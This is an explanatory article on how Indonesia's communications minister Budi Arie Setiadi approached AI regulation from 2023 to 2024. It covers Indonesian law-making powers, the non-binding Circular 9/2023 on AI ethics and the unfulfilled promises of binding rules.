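# Budi Arie Setiadi on whether Indonesia needs binding AI regulation

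## What powers did the minister have to regulate AI?

Budi Arie Setiadi is an Indonesian politician who served as Minister of Communication and Informatics from 17 July 2023 to 20 October 2024, the last fifteen months of President Joko Widodo's government. When he took office, Indonesia had no law or regulation specifically for artificial intelligence. In December 2023 he signed Circular 9/2023, a non-binding letter of guidance on AI ethics, and said that binding rules would follow. An Indonesian minister can issue some kinds of binding rule alone but needs the president or parliament for others, so Setiadi may not have been able to issue the promised rules himself.

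The ministry, known by its Indonesian abbreviation Kominfo, oversaw telecommunications, online services and public information, and could block websites. Setiadi had been deputy minister for villages before he took it over. Prosecutors had arrested the previous minister, Johnny G. Plate, in May 2023 in a corruption case over mobile-phone towers in remote areas, and the coordinating minister Mahfud MD had run Kominfo in the interim. Nezar Patria became deputy minister the day Setiadi took over and often spoke for the ministry on AI, so some of its statements on the subject are his rather than Setiadi's. A second deputy, Angga Raka Prabowo, joined in August 2024. When President Prabowo Subianto took office that October, Meutya Hafid succeeded Setiadi and the ministry became the Ministry of Communication and Digital Affairs, or Komdigi.

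### From circular to law

Law 12 of 2011, which parliament amended in 2019 and 2022, sets out how Indonesian authorities make rules. The state audit board (BPK) compares the three versions in *Matriks Perbandingan Perubahan Undang-Undang Nomor 12 Tahun 2011* (2022). All three define a regulation as a written rule with legal norms that bind people generally, which a state body or authorised official makes by a procedure fixed in legislation. A circular letter (*surat edaran*) does not meet that definition. The constitutional scholar Jimly Asshiddiqie, cited in *Analisis Yuridis Keberadaan Peraturan Bersama Menteri dalam Sistem Peraturan*, noted that Indonesia's central bank had used circulars to set rules for banks although the legislative system recognises no such instrument.

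The table sets out the forms that matter for AI, from weakest to strongest.

| Form | Who issues it | Whom it binds | Sanctions | Procedure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circular letter | A minister or other official | Nobody outside the issuer's own staff | None of its own | Signature; Law 12/2011 sets no procedure |
| Ministerial regulation (Permen) | A minister | The public, within the ministry's field | Administrative, such as blocking a service, where higher rules allow it | Drafting in the ministry, a check against other rules, publication in the state gazette; the president's approval for far-reaching drafts |
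| Presidential regulation (Perpres) | The president | The public and state bodies, across ministries | Administrative | Drafting by several ministries, a check against other rules, the president's signature |
| Government regulation | The president, to carry out a law | The public and state bodies | Administrative, within the limits of the law it carries out | Drafting by several ministries, a check against other rules, the president's signature |
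| Law (undang-undang) | The House of Representatives (DPR) and the president jointly | Everyone | Criminal, civil and administrative | Normally a place on the national legislation programme and an academic paper, then debate and joint approval |

Article 7 of Law 12/2011 ranks the main forms of legislation, from the constitution down to city and regency regulations, but does not include ministerial regulations. Article 8 still makes them binding if a higher rule calls for them or if they fall within the minister's authority. A minister can therefore bind companies without a vote in parliament, but needs a legal basis to do so.

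Kominfo had already used a ministerial regulation to block online services. Its Ministerial Regulation 5 of 2020 required private providers of electronic systems, including foreign ones, to register with the ministry. In July 2022 the ministry blocked PayPal, Yahoo and the games platform Steam, among others, for failing to register. It restored access to those three by 2 August. The ministry needed no new law for this, because the regulation was based on a 2019 government regulation issued under the Electronic Information and Transactions Law (ITE Law), the main statute for online conduct.

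A ministerial regulation could not create criminal penalties, because Article 15 of Law 12/2011 allows only laws to do so at the national level. A minister who wanted prison terms for some misuse of AI would have had to rely on existing statutory offences or seek a new law from the DPR. Ministerial regulations are also poorly suited to directing other ministries, and AI in hospitals or banks falls largely under other authorities. Since 2021, a minister has also needed the president's approval for any draft regulation that is strategic, affects the public widely or covers matters under more than one ministry. A general regulation on AI would very probably have met at least one of those tests.

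A presidential regulation avoids the problem of other ministries. Law 12/2011, in the wording BPK reproduces, lets the president issue one either to carry out the command of a higher rule or to exercise the powers of government. Because of the second ground, the president did not have to wait for parliament to pass an AI law first. However, a presidential regulation could not create new crimes.

A law takes the longest to make. The government and the DPR first agree on a list of bills, the national legislation programme (Prolegnas), and a bill's sponsor normally prepares an academic paper explaining the legal problem and proposed remedy. The 2022 amendment also strengthened the public's part in law-making. According to BPK, people have a right to state their opinion, have it considered, and receive an explanation or answer. The amendment also added the "omnibus" method of drafting.

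Setiadi could sign a circular at any time. He could also issue a ministerial regulation for online services if existing statutes provided a basis for it and the president did not object. He could propose broader rules, but others would decide whether to adopt them.

### What already applied to AI

The absence of an AI law did not leave AI systems outside the law. The Indonesian law firm SSEK explains the position in SSEK's *Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in Indonesia* (2024). On its reading, AI counts as an "electronic agent" under the ITE Law of 2008: a device within an electronic system, operated by a person, that acts automatically on electronic information. Government Regulation 71 of 2019, which carries out that law, places duties on whoever runs the agent. The operator has to

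- act prudently,
- secure and integrate its information systems,
- keep control over the security of transactions,
- run the service cost-effectively and efficiently,
- and protect consumers as other legislation requires.

The operator is also liable for losses the AI causes, unless the user's negligence caused them, in which case the user is liable. For example, a company in Jakarta whose automated system wrongly cancelled a customer's order could not avoid liability by blaming the software.

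These duties are general, though, and SSEK says that neither text deals specifically with AI or its branches. The legislature wrote the definition of an electronic agent in 2008 with automated transactions in mind. It fits a program that completes a sale much better than it fits a model that writes essays or produces convincing fake videos, and it sets no rules for developers on training data or testing before release.

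It was also unclear whether Kominfo could use its registration rules to regulate ChatGPT, the best-known AI product of the day. According to the New Zealand Embassy in Jakarta's *Indonesia's National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a report for exporters from the month Setiadi took office, ChatGPT was not on the register, and the government had not officially decided whether it was an electronic system. The embassy thought registration would become compulsory if ChatGPT earned revenue in Indonesia, for instance from paid subscriptions. The government could then tax it and supervise its content.

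The newest relevant statute was the Personal Data Protection Law, Law 27 of 2022 (PDP Law). It covers the personal data that AI systems use and some of the decisions they produce, though it does not regulate AI as such. A person may object to a decision based solely on automated processing, including profiling, if it has legal consequences or a significant effect on them. Organisations must assess the impact of high-risk processing, including such decisions, beforehand. Breaches can bring administrative fines of up to 2 per cent of annual revenue, and the law also contains criminal offences. It came into force in October 2022 with a two-year adjustment period, which organisations were still in in July 2023. The period ended on 17 October 2024, three days before Setiadi left the ministry.

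### The national strategy of 2020

Indonesia also had a national AI plan, the National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence 2020–2045 (Stranas KA), which the government launched on 10 August 2020. The technology agency BPPT had convened working groups for the strategy, with members from ministries, universities, companies and professional bodies, and published it as *Strategi Nasional Kecerdasan Artifisial Indonesia Tahun 2020-2045* (2020). Kominfo officials sat on both the drafting team and the working group for ethics and policy. The strategy has four focus areas (ethics and policy, talent, infrastructure and data, and industrial research) and five priority sectors (health, bureaucratic reform, education and research, food security, and mobility and smart cities).

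The document stated that Indonesia had no regulatory instrument on AI ethics, no body to supervise AI's development and use, and no national standard for it. It identified a basis for regulation in the constitution and in Pancasila, the five founding principles of the Indonesian state, but nobody had turned these principles into rules for developers.

BPPT proposed two new bodies in its list of measures on ethics and policy. A Data Ethics Council would write rules for sharing data and oversee its use, and a National Data and AI Ethics Council would supervise the responsible use of AI in society. The descriptions don't make clear how the two would divide the work. A later chapter discusses a third body, an ethics commission under a 2019 law on science and technology. It would be temporary, with members from several disciplines, and could review projects, investigate breaches of a code of ethics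 and impose sanctions. The national council was not created during Setiadi's tenure, and the law firm HSF Kramer still described it as a plan in 2026.

On the content of future rules, the drafters distinguished four kinds:

1. rules for particular technologies, such as facial recognition and automated decisions;
2. rules for particular uses, such as finance, health and the management of staff;
3. criminal and civil liability for unintended harm;
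4. codes of ethics that take up proposals from industry and other groups.

Circular 9/2023 would later belong to the fourth kind, a code of ethics, which the drafters did not present as a substitute for the other three. They also held that an AI system, as a human product, cannot have rights and duties of its own, so responsibility stays with people and organisations. The ethical values they listed included privacy, transparency, technical robustness, non-discrimination and human oversight. They described several forms of oversight, from a person who can intervene in every decision to one who monitors the system as a whole and decides whether and when to use it.

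The strategy is less clear about who should be in charge. BPPT named eleven bodies with overlapping powers over AI, including Kominfo, the research, industry, trade and law ministries, and the National Cyber and Crypto Agency (BSSN). Kominfo's clearest task in the legal programme was to see the data protection bill through parliament, which was done by the time Setiadi became minister. Kominfo and BSSN were also to make sure that a 2016 ministerial regulation on information security worked in practice. The strategy describes the existing rules on the subject as broad enough but poorly implemented. The tasks closest to regulating AI itself, the ethics commission and a presidential regulation, went to the research ministry.

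Stranas KA was not legally binding, so a ministry could ignore its recommendations without breaking any law. The strategy implied this itself by recommending that it be turned into a presidential regulation, which would legally bind each stakeholder to the targets. It placed that step in the medium term because writing such a regulation could take more than a year. In later legal commentary, SSEK calls the strategy a guideline for ministries and other stakeholders, and Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence in Indonesia*, a guide for lawyers, states that it is not a binding regulatory instrument.

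### The draft at the research agency

By mid-2023 BPPT had become part of the National Research and Innovation Agency (BRIN). In 2022 BRIN set up a research centre for AI and cybersecurity, whose tasks included drafting new AI regulations. The New Zealand Embassy in Jakarta reported in July 2023 that the recommended presidential regulation might be issued as early as the end of that year. Officials would then write the implementing regulations over the next two years, to take effect by the end of 2025. The drafting team included KORIKA, which brings together government, industry, academics and community groups much as the strategy had proposed.

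The embassy's wording was cautious ("may be codified"), and it said it would monitor whether the draft stayed on schedule. Its account is nonetheless good evidence of what was publicly known at the time, since diplomats wrote it for businesses with no stake in Indonesian politics and before Setiadi had made any promise about AI. The idea of binding rules predated Setiadi's tenure, and another agency was handling the main draft.

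That division of labour continued after the target date. In a February opinion article in the *Jakarta Post*, *Clear and timely regulation key to Indonesia's AI ecosystem*, Haryanto (2024) wrote that many people assumed Kominfo would be the lead regulator, but BRIN was leading work on the presidential regulation. The financial regulator OJK had already issued voluntary AI guidance for financial technology companies, and BSSN was preparing ethical standards. Haryanto urged the government to choose one institution as the hub for AI regulation. As minister, Setiadi could argue that Kominfo should be the hub, but he had no power to make that decision himself.

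## Why did Setiadi begin with guidance?

A circular was the only AI instrument Setiadi could issue immediately and on his own authority. Six weeks after he took office, Kominfo announced that it was preparing one. Nezar Patria did most of the explaining until 13 December 2023, when Setiadi gave his own reason. He said that guidance was a starting point and that the ministry would adjust the level of regulation as AI developed.

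### From August to the November draft

In early August the ministry was not inclined to restrict AI. At an AI conference in Jakarta on 10 August, Nezar told reporters that the government was "not in a hurry" to prohibit things and was still mapping problems such as misinformation, according to VOI's *Regarding AI Regulations In Indonesia, Deputy Minister Of Communication And Information* (2023). Rizal (2023) also quoted him as saying that discussion had not yet reached the kind of regulation people feared would limit AI. Both remarks concerned bans and limits, and Nezar did not say that every kind of rule could wait. He was also not quoting Setiadi.

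The ministry announced on 30 August, at a data protection forum in Bali, that it would write a circular on AI ethics. Its immediate concern was personal data. Nezar said that developers who use automated tools to collect training data from the internet must respect copyright and privacy (Rochman and Adji, 2023, *Ministry drafting AI use guidelines to protect personal data*). He mentioned that 12 data protection authorities had jointly warned about this "scraping".

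Mondaq's legal note *Draft Circular Letter on Ethical Guidelines for Use of Artificial Intelligence* credits this announcement to the minister and cites a ministry press release, but the news reports credit Nezar. VOI's *Kominfo Godok Regulation On The Utilization Of AI Artificial Intelligence In Indonesia* (2023) lists Setiadi at the event, but the only view Nezar attributed to him there was that the PDP Law required an implementing regulation. The announcement is therefore good evidence of the ministry's plan but not of what Setiadi thought about AI.

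Officials shared a four-page version of the draft guidance on 27 November, when the ministry held a discussion with outside groups. The draft applied to companies under KBLI 62015, the code for AI-based programming businesses in Indonesia's industrial classification. It recommended that programmers prepare a risk management strategy for an AI "disaster", with procedures for reporting and recovery, but did not explain what would count as one, according to Voice of Indonesia's *Indonesia EU arrange guidelines on AI* (2023).

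Nezar told the press that day that the letter would be an ethical guide without legal force. But *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), published by the ministry's magazine Kominfo Next, quotes him as saying that the government needed to start thinking about legally binding regulation to protect users and the public. He also asked whether the ITE Law and its implementing regulation were an adequate response to the disruption AI was causing. So the ministry already planned to issue guidance first and binding rules later before Setiadi spoke about it in December.

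The practical case for a circular was speed. Nandini, a legislative drafter in the ministry's legal bureau, explains in *Telaah Untuk Pertanyaan Regulasi Kecerdasan Artifisial* that the ministry wanted to fill a legal gap while it prepared legislation, which would take longer, and that a circular is also flexible. Nandini wrote this after the ministry became Komdigi, so it may make the reasoning of 2023 look more orderly than it was, but it fits what Nezar said at the time.

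### Setiadi's remarks of 13 December

On 13 December Setiadi told reporters that the guideline was "just a starter to wait for the next development". Maharso and Alfarizi (2023) reported in *Kominfo Ministry to Launch Ethical Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence* that it would take the form of a circular or a ministerial regulation, depending on need. The choice mattered because a ministerial regulation can bind companies. Eight days earlier, Nezar had said that the ministry would issue a circular, with no binding consequences.

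Setiadi probably wasn't seriously considering a binding rule for that month. The draft was already written as a circular, and he signed it six days later, probably too soon to clear a ministerial regulation. His remark makes more sense as a statement that the form of regulation could become stricter in the longer term.

Setiadi also cited Europe as a model. "Europe has already issued such a regulation," he said, according to Voice of Indonesia's *Indonesia to Regulate AI, Balancing Innovation and Ethics* (2023), and Indonesia would emulate what developed countries had done. He was wrong about the EU's AI Act. Negotiators had reached only a political agreement, late on 8 December, after talks that began that week. When Meyer (2023) described the deal three days later in *A lot of people aren't happy with Europe's new AI Act*, the European Parliament and the member states had yet to approve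 the text, which entered into force on 1 August 2024. Nezar had been more accurate in November, when he said that the EU was still working on its law.

A more charitable reading is that the ministry meant the ethical guidelines that an EU expert group published in 2019. Maharso and Alfarizi reported that the ministry would learn from countries that already had such guidelines, such as those in Europe. But Voice of Indonesia described a recent European instrument, which fits the AI Act much better.

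The Act was also an odd model for a document that might have no legal force. Under the EU agreement, the rules become stricter as the risk of an AI system rises. Developers of general-purpose models, such as the one behind ChatGPT, must be open about their training data and disclose when AI has produced a text or image. Circular 9/2023 has no risk tiers and cannot compel disclosure. Setiadi seems to have borrowed mainly Europe's aims. Voice of Indonesia reported that he wanted to protect democracy, the rule of law and fundamental rights while attracting investment and encouraging innovation.

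His praise for Europe was also hard to reconcile with what the ministry had said two weeks before. Juwita (2023), in *Indonesia pursues local, softer approach to AI regulation*, reported that the government wanted its own "local" approach and did not intend to mirror other nations' rules. That report quotes Nezar, not Setiadi, so it does not show that the minister changed his mind. The ministry was still borrowing foreign principles, though not laws. Nezar cited UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics as a reference for Indonesian policy and pointed to Singapore's governance framework as an example. Setiadi's promise to emulate developed countries went further than this, but the circular that followed copied no European obligation.

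Experts doubted the local approach because Indonesia mostly uses AI that others develop. Their doubts are partly justified, since a country with few developers has less influence over how companies design their systems, and foreign companies may find it easier to follow rules like those they already face elsewhere.

Another report from 13 December, by Voice of Indonesia, paraphrases Setiadi as wanting to regulate AI's application and not the technology itself, but also quotes him as wanting to "regulate the technology so we can suppress its likely negative impacts". Maharso and Alfarizi translate what looks like the same remark as a wish to regulate "the minimization of its negative impacts". The apparent contradiction may come from translation. In all three versions Setiadi is concerned with harmful effects, but he is not quoted as promising to leave the technology itself alone. The circular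 covers the programming of AI as well as its use, so it did not leave the technology alone either.

### How Setiadi weighed innovation against risk

Setiadi set out the economic case when he presented the circular on 22 December. He said AI was projected to generate US$142.3 billion worldwide in 2023 and could contribute up to US$1 trillion to the GDP of the ASEAN countries by 2030, including US$366 billion from Indonesia (ANTARA, 2023). For comparison, Indonesia's GDP in 2023 was about US$1.4 trillion.

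The US$366 billion figure is weaker than it sounds because officials were not consistent about what it measured. Nezar had used it in November, citing Statista, Kearney and CSET. Kominfo Next describes the US$1 trillion for ASEAN as the market value of AI in one place, but in another treats Indonesia's share as a contribution to growth. According to UGM, a university in Yogyakarta, Nezar applied the same US$366 billion to Indonesia's entire digital economy. In a speech urging businesses to adopt AI on 15 June 2024, Setiadi again presented the figure as AI's contribution to GDP.

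Even if the US$366 billion estimate is right, it is a reason to want companies to use AI, which a government could want under either guidance or binding law. It does not show that guidance is better. In his reported remarks, Setiadi did not argue that binding rules would cost Indonesia part of that sum. On 13 December he presented regulation as a way to attract investment, and at the launch he said that binding rules would bring legal certainty.

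Setiadi named only two harms at the launch, biased information and the loss of jobs to automation, though his ministry had raised others. During November Nezar had also spoken about deepfakes, disinformation before elections, breaches of privacy and AI-generated pornography that targets women. InfoKomputer's *Tata Kelola Jadi Kunci Terpenting Inovasi dan Memaksimalkan Potensi AI* reported that when Setiadi addressed the telecommunications industry, he listed a lack of skills, difficult integration and worries about security. The first two are obstacles for companies that want to adopt AI more than harms to the public.

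Setiadi's remarks suggest he wanted AI to be widely used, with some protection against its side effects. "In principle, we are not rejecting technological development," he said on 13 December. He did not say how serious a harm would have to be before guidance was no longer enough.

Stranas KA, the 2020 national AI strategy, could have supported Setiadi's approach, since it had already proposed both ethical codes and binding rules. However, no quotation of him mentioning the strategy has been found from any point in his tenure. Kominfo Next mentions it, but in the magazine's own narration, beside remarks by Nezar. Setiadi may have referred to it in speeches that the press did not quote. On the available evidence, he justified the circular by citing the rapid spread of AI and foreign examples, and did not present it as a step in carrying out the strategy.

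### What Circular 9/2023 contains

Setiadi signed the circular on 19 December. The final version addresses more organisations than the November draft. It covers KBLI 62015 businesses and public and private operators of electronic systems, including government bodies and companies that run online services. Setiadi said foreign platforms operating in Indonesia, such as Meta and Google, should heed it too, according to VOI's *Kominfo Officially Issues Ministerial Circular On Artificial Intelligence Ethics* (2023).

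The Indonesian law firm behind Assegaf Hamzah & Partners' *The Resurgence of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) finds only one key requirement in it: those who carry out AI programming should develop and apply internal guidelines on AI ethics. The guidelines should reflect nine values:

1. inclusivity,
2. humanity, which includes human rights and freedom of thought,
3. safety,
4. accessibility,
5. transparency about the data used,
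6. credibility and accountability,
7. personal data protection,
8. environmental sustainability,
9. intellectual property.

Democracy is not on the list, although Kominfo Next had named it as one of the draft's principles and Setiadi had spoken on 13 December about protecting it.

The circular also deals with decisions that affect people. Susanto (2023) reported in *Indonesia Regulates the Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) for the Digital Industry* that Setiadi said organisations should ensure that AI does not set policy or make decisions "that involves humanity". The law firm Assegaf Hamzah & Partners read this more narrowly, as a rule against AI being the *sole* basis for such decisions. For example, a hospital might use software to rank patients for treatment and have a doctor approve each ranking. The firm's reading would allow this, but Setiadi's wording leaves it unclear.

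"This circular is not legally binding but rather serves as a guideline," Setiadi said at the launch, as ANTARA (2023) reported in English. He added that anyone developing or using AI still had to comply with existing legislation, such as the ITE Law and the PDP Law.

Companies that violated the circular could face penalties only if their conduct also broke a binding rule. ANTARA's summary of this point could mislead because it suggests that violating the circular could itself lead to penalties. A company that exposed its customers' personal data through an AI system, for example, might breach the PDP Law. A company that built a service that was merely hard for some people to use would fall short of the circular's value of accessibility, but neither Setiadi nor the ministry identified a penalty for that.

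### A company that ignores the circular

Suppose a company in Bandung, registered under KBLI 62015, runs an online chatbot in February 2024. It has no AI ethics policy and does not tell users that AI writes the answers. At the launch, Nezar had given that kind of disclosure as an example of transparency.

Under the circular itself, the ministry could write to the company to ask it to change, or criticise it publicly. It could not fine the company or block the chatbot for ignoring the letter.

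The ministry could, however, demand the missing policy under a binding rule that was older than the circular. Assegaf Hamzah & Partners point out that a 2021 ministerial regulation already required KBLI 62015 businesses to prepare and implement an internal policy on data and AI ethics. But this would not make the nine values compulsory, because the company could write a policy that left out the disclosure of AI-generated answers. The 2021 duty also applied only to businesses in that category, so a bank or a hospital outside it had no such obligation.

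The ITE and PDP Laws would help if the chatbot caused a harm they covered. Failing to label its answers would probably not count as one. If the chatbot revealed customers' personal data, the ministry could look to the PDP Law, but the law's adjustment period was still running, and the government had not yet created the separate agency that was to oversee it.

A senior ministry official also suggested that the ministry could use Article 40A of the amended ITE Law if it thought a company was not following the ethics requirements, according to Assegaf Hamzah & Partners. The article comes from the Republic of Indonesia's *Undang-Undang Republik Indonesia Nomor 1 Tahun 2024* (2024), which took effect on 2 January 2024, two weeks after Setiadi signed the circular. Article 40A makes the government responsible for encouraging a fair, accountable, safe and innovative digital ecosystem. To that end,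 the government may order the operator of an electronic system to adjust the system or take other specific action.

The law's official explanatory notes say that the government may, for example, tell an operator to add or restrict a feature, or forbid the use of a feature in Indonesia. In the Bandung case, the ministry could order the company to label the chatbot's answers as AI-generated. If the company refused, it could face a written warning, a fine, a temporary suspension or the blocking of access. The company's offence would be disobeying the order, and the ministry would have used the circular only as a guide to what to order.

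This faced two obstacles in early 2024. First, Article 40A leaves the details of the government's power, the operator's duty and the sanctions to a government regulation, which did not yet exist. The ministry could argue that the law already empowered it to issue orders, but a company facing a fine could reasonably have asked how officials had set the amount. Second, the article applies only to operators of electronic systems. If the Bandung company merely wrote software for a client who ran the chatbot, the ministry would have to direct its order to the client.

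Assegaf Hamzah & Partners believed the drafters had deliberately made the wording broad so that it could cover any situation. The broad wording made Article 40A potentially much stronger than the circular, but also a poor substitute for AI rules, because a company could not know in advance which features the ministry might order it to change.

### Was the circular toothless?

Within a week of the launch, Hadi (2023) reported in *Indonesia's AI guideline toothless and ineffective, analysts say* that analysts considered the guidelines ineffective because they were not binding. They wanted the government to concentrate on legislation for critical infrastructure, such as the cybersecurity bill, to prepare for binding AI rules. Other experts told the same newspaper that the circular was a crucial step towards such rules.

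Both sides expected binding rules eventually, and nobody claimed that the circular could force a company to do anything. They disagreed over what should come first. The critics' preferred bill would have created enforceable duties on cybersecurity, but it would not by itself have given AI developers guidance on bias or automated decisions. The circular at least set out the ministry's expectations, which a company that wanted to behave well could follow at little cost, though it did nothing about companies that did not want to.

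Assegaf Hamzah & Partners sided with the ministry in January 2024. The firm thought ethical guidelines were appropriate for the time being because they would guide developers without holding back a young industry. It expected customers' experience to show when stricter rules were needed. But customers often cannot see the harm. Someone a biased system rejects for a loan, for example, may never learn that AI was involved.

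The ministry soon conceded much of the critics' point. Nezar acknowledged in January that many people were asking what use the circular was, and called it "soft regulation", according to InfoKomputer's *Kominfo Sebut Surat Edaran Tata Kelola AI Jadi Pelengkap UU ITE PDP*. Later that month the ministry argued for comprehensive AI regulation because compliance with the circular was not mandatory, as Republika's *Kominfo Pushes for Comprehensive AI Regulation* (2024) reported. Its defence of the circular as a first step now depended on whether the government would introduce comprehensive regulation.

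## Which binding rules did Setiadi promise, and did the position change?

Setiadi promised a law on AI. When he presented Circular 9/2023 to the press on 22 December 2023, he called it a bridge to "a more comprehensive law" and said a bill would have to wait until after the 2024 elections. Other officials later spoke of a ministerial or presidential regulation that could come sooner, but no report quotes Setiadi committing to either. His commitment to binding rules grew firmer in late 2023, but in 2024 he spoke of them only vaguely.

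### The promise of 22 December 2023

Reports of the press conference differ on whether drafting had begun. VOI's *After The SE, Kominfo Working On AI Regulations That Are Legally Binding* quotes Setiadi as saying "we are drafting a legally binding regulation". According to ANTARA (2023), he said the ministry would soon "start to prepare" one.

The Indonesian quotations in InfoKomputer explain much of the difference, because Setiadi seems to have said something close to both. He said the ministry *akan mulai* (will begin) taking steps towards binding rules, and later that it *terus mempersiapkan* (keeps preparing). "Drafting" may be a loose translation of the second remark. He also hoped that studies the ministry had already prepared would speed up discussion in the DPR. The ministry probably had some studies in December 2023 but no draft. A month later, Nezar Patria still described work on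 a ministerial regulation as just starting.

The only kind of binding rule Setiadi named that day was an *undang-undang*, a law. This is easy to misread because "regulation" in English, like *regulasi* in Indonesian, can mean anything from a ministerial regulation to a statute. He said the ministry would watch how society developed in the meantime, which left room to adjust the plan. In the reported remarks, he did not say whom the law would bind or what it would forbid.

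### What the election timetable implied

Setiadi explained the delay by saying that a law has to go through the legislature, the DPR, which was about to change. The ministry would wait for the new DPR and then seek a place for the bill in Prolegnas, the national legislation programme.

Indonesians voted on 14 February 2024. The new DPR took its seats on 1 October and Setiadi left office on 20 October, so on his own timetable he had 19 days to get a bill onto the programme and through parliament. The government had submitted the PDP bill in January 2020, and the DPR approved it more than two and a half years later, in September 2022. Unless the next president kept Setiadi in the post, somebody else would in effect have to deliver the law he had promised.

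The wait was a political judgement, not a legal requirement. The outgoing DPR could pass laws until the end of September 2024, and it had approved an amendment to the ITE Law less than three weeks before Setiadi spoke. Since 2019, a DPR has also been able to hand a bill to its successor once detailed discussion has begun. But Kominfo needed a bill to use either route and probably did not have one, so the lack of a draft was at least as big an obstacle as the elections.

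The elections were also no reason to delay a ministerial or presidential regulation, since neither needs a vote in the DPR. Setiadi did not mention this option on 22 December, but his deputy took it up four weeks later.

### What other officials said in 2024

On 19 January, Nezar said he aimed to introduce a ministerial regulation before President Joko Widodo's term ended in October. Juwita (2024), in *Indonesia looking to introduce binding AI regulation this year*, reported that the ministry saw the regulation as a stepping stone to an AI law, which requires more complex formalities. This added a middle step to the plan Setiadi had described. Nezar said the ministry would "delve into" ministerial regulations with stakeholders that year, which was more modest than Juwita's headline. VOI's *Kominfo Is Investigating The Preparation Of AI Regulations* also reported that the ministry was only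 starting the work.

Ten days later Usman Kansong, the ministry's director general of public information, pointed instead to the presidential regulation that BRIN was drafting, as ANTARA reported. Expat Life Indonesia (2024) adds that he considered this route faster and that the ministry wanted rules in place before 2026, when he expected the EU's AI Act to take effect. He was partly concerned that digital platforms were using journalists' work without permission, and he doubted that separate rules on publishers' rights would solve this.

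Kansong also hoped that the draft would "become a law soon". A presidential regulation does not turn into a statute, so he probably meant that it would gain legal force.

The two plans were compatible, and Kansong expected rules at several levels. But neither official was reported as saying that Setiadi had chosen between them.

Nezar became less definite about the form the rules would take as the year went on. In April he told ANTARA that the government was studying whether to regulate AI by law or "gradually", starting with a ministerial regulation, a question he had seemed to settle in January. On 6 May he said that either a ministerial or a presidential regulation was in preparation and that he expected it before the new government took over, with a law to follow, according to Kompas' *The Government will issue a Presidential Regulation and Ministerial Regulation* (2024).

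Nezar gave the most detailed description of the planned rules from these months in May. He said they would bind the technology industry more strongly than the circular and would contain fuller definitions and legal provisions on developing and using AI. The ministry would consult companies and academics after completing the draft. He also claimed that Indonesia was at the forefront in ASEAN because it would issue regulations where others had guidelines. That claim was premature, since Indonesia itself had only a guideline so far.

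Wahyudi Djafar, who directed the policy research group ELSAM, said at the same event that the regulation should cover general principles, industry development, categories of risk and the institutions responsible. The circular dealt mainly with general principles, so much of the difficult drafting remained to be done.

By 3 September the ministry had still not decided whether the rules should be a ministerial or a presidential regulation. VOI's *Kominfo Still Considers A Suitable Approach For AI Advanced Regulations* reports that Nezar was still consulting on this but aimed to complete the rules in October. He hoped that the next government would produce an AI law. InfoKomputer quotes him as saying that the ministry was "still drafting" a ministerial regulation, and reports that the rules were under study and would need time for dialogue with experts and industry.

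That made the October target unrealistic, especially as either form would probably have needed the president's approval.

Six days later Wijaya Kusumawardhana, an expert adviser to the minister, said "what is most important right now is having a guideline", according to ANTARA's *Govt tailoring AI policies to benefit society* (2024). On 2 October Nezar said both the circular and a future regulation at the level of a law would put innovation first. In InfoKomputer's *Kominfo pastikan penyusunan regulasi AI utamakan prinsip inovasi* (2024), he says the government would prepare the law-level regulation later (*nantinya*), and the article does not mention the October target. He pointed instead to existing laws, which he said could limit AI's negative effects although they don't deal with AI specifically.

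Setiadi left office 18 days later without issuing a binding AI regulation. In January 2025 his successor, Meutya Hafid, promised one within three months, The Jakarta Post reported in *Indonesia vows to complete AI regulation in three months* (2025).

### What Setiadi himself said in 2024

Setiadi's own record for the year is much thinner. Most of what he said about regulation dates from one week in April.

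On 19 April, Tony Blair, the former British prime minister, who leads an institute that advises governments, visited the ministry. According to VOI's *Welcoming Tony Blair, The Minister Of Communication And Information Asks For Support*, Setiadi asked for the institute's support in working out suitable AI rules because Indonesia had only the circular. In *Kominfo gandeng Tony Blair untuk bikin regulatory framework AI*, Fachrizal attributes a stronger statement to Setiadi, that Indonesia had no regulatory framework for AI and that concerns about safety, ethics and trust called for "adequate or comprehensive" regulation.

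This would be Setiadi's clearest call for regulation in 2024, but the attribution is doubtful. Fachrizal also credits Setiadi with a remark about Blair's offer of cooperation that VOI and ANTARA attribute to Nezar. Setiadi and Nezar met Blair together, and Fachrizal's article may have merged their comments. The request for support is more reliable evidence of Setiadi's view than the call for comprehensive rules.

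A few days later Setiadi said the government was preparing regulations on AI governance. VOI's *Kominfo Explores RAM To Create AI Governance Regulations In Indonesia*, which quotes him on 25 April, reports that the ministry would draw on other countries' best practice and on UNESCO's Readiness Assessment Methodology. The methodology is a set of questions about a country's laws, society, economy, education and infrastructure that a government can use to judge how prepared it is for AI. Damazo-Santos (2024), in *Indonesia looking at 'blend' of EU, US approaches to AI regulation*, reported that the minister was looking to combine European and American approaches, whereas in December he had named only Europe as a model.

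Setiadi described the work as both "horizontal" and "vertical". Horizontal rules apply across the economy, and he listed the ITE Law, the PDP Law and the circular. Vertical rules apply to single sectors, such as finance or health. Nezar had already used the same two terms on 6 March, according to DataGuidance's *Indonesia* (2024).

All three items on Setiadi's horizontal list already existed, and one was the non-binding circular. A government could follow this approach by adding some rules for banks and hospitals, without making a general AI regulation. His April remarks therefore committed him to less than his December promise of a law did.

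They are also poor evidence of progress on a draft. Digital Policy Alert's *Announced Artificial Intelligence Governance Bill* (2024), an entry in a database of digital regulation, treats the ministry's 23 April announcement as the start of drafting. But DataGuidance's note on the same announcement says only that the ministry was "currently preparing" regulations, and does not mention a bill. Four months after Setiadi reportedly said drafting was under way, it was still unclear whether it had started.

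In his other reported speeches, Setiadi said even less about binding rules. At an undated telecommunications event, he called for proper AI governance. InfoKomputer's report of the speech lists the EU's AI Act, an American executive order and China's interim measures on generative AI, then presents the circular as Indonesia's response. This comparison makes the circular seem stronger than it is, since the European and Chinese rules, unlike the circular, bind companies.

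At an IBM conference, apparently in mid-2024, Setiadi said the government was working towards "comprehensive AI governance", according to InfoKomputer's *Hadapi tantangan AI Kominfo dorong penerapan tata kelola AI global*. The Indonesian term, *tata kelola*, is broader than regulation. The article mentions a scholarship programme for digital skills as one of the ministry's efforts.

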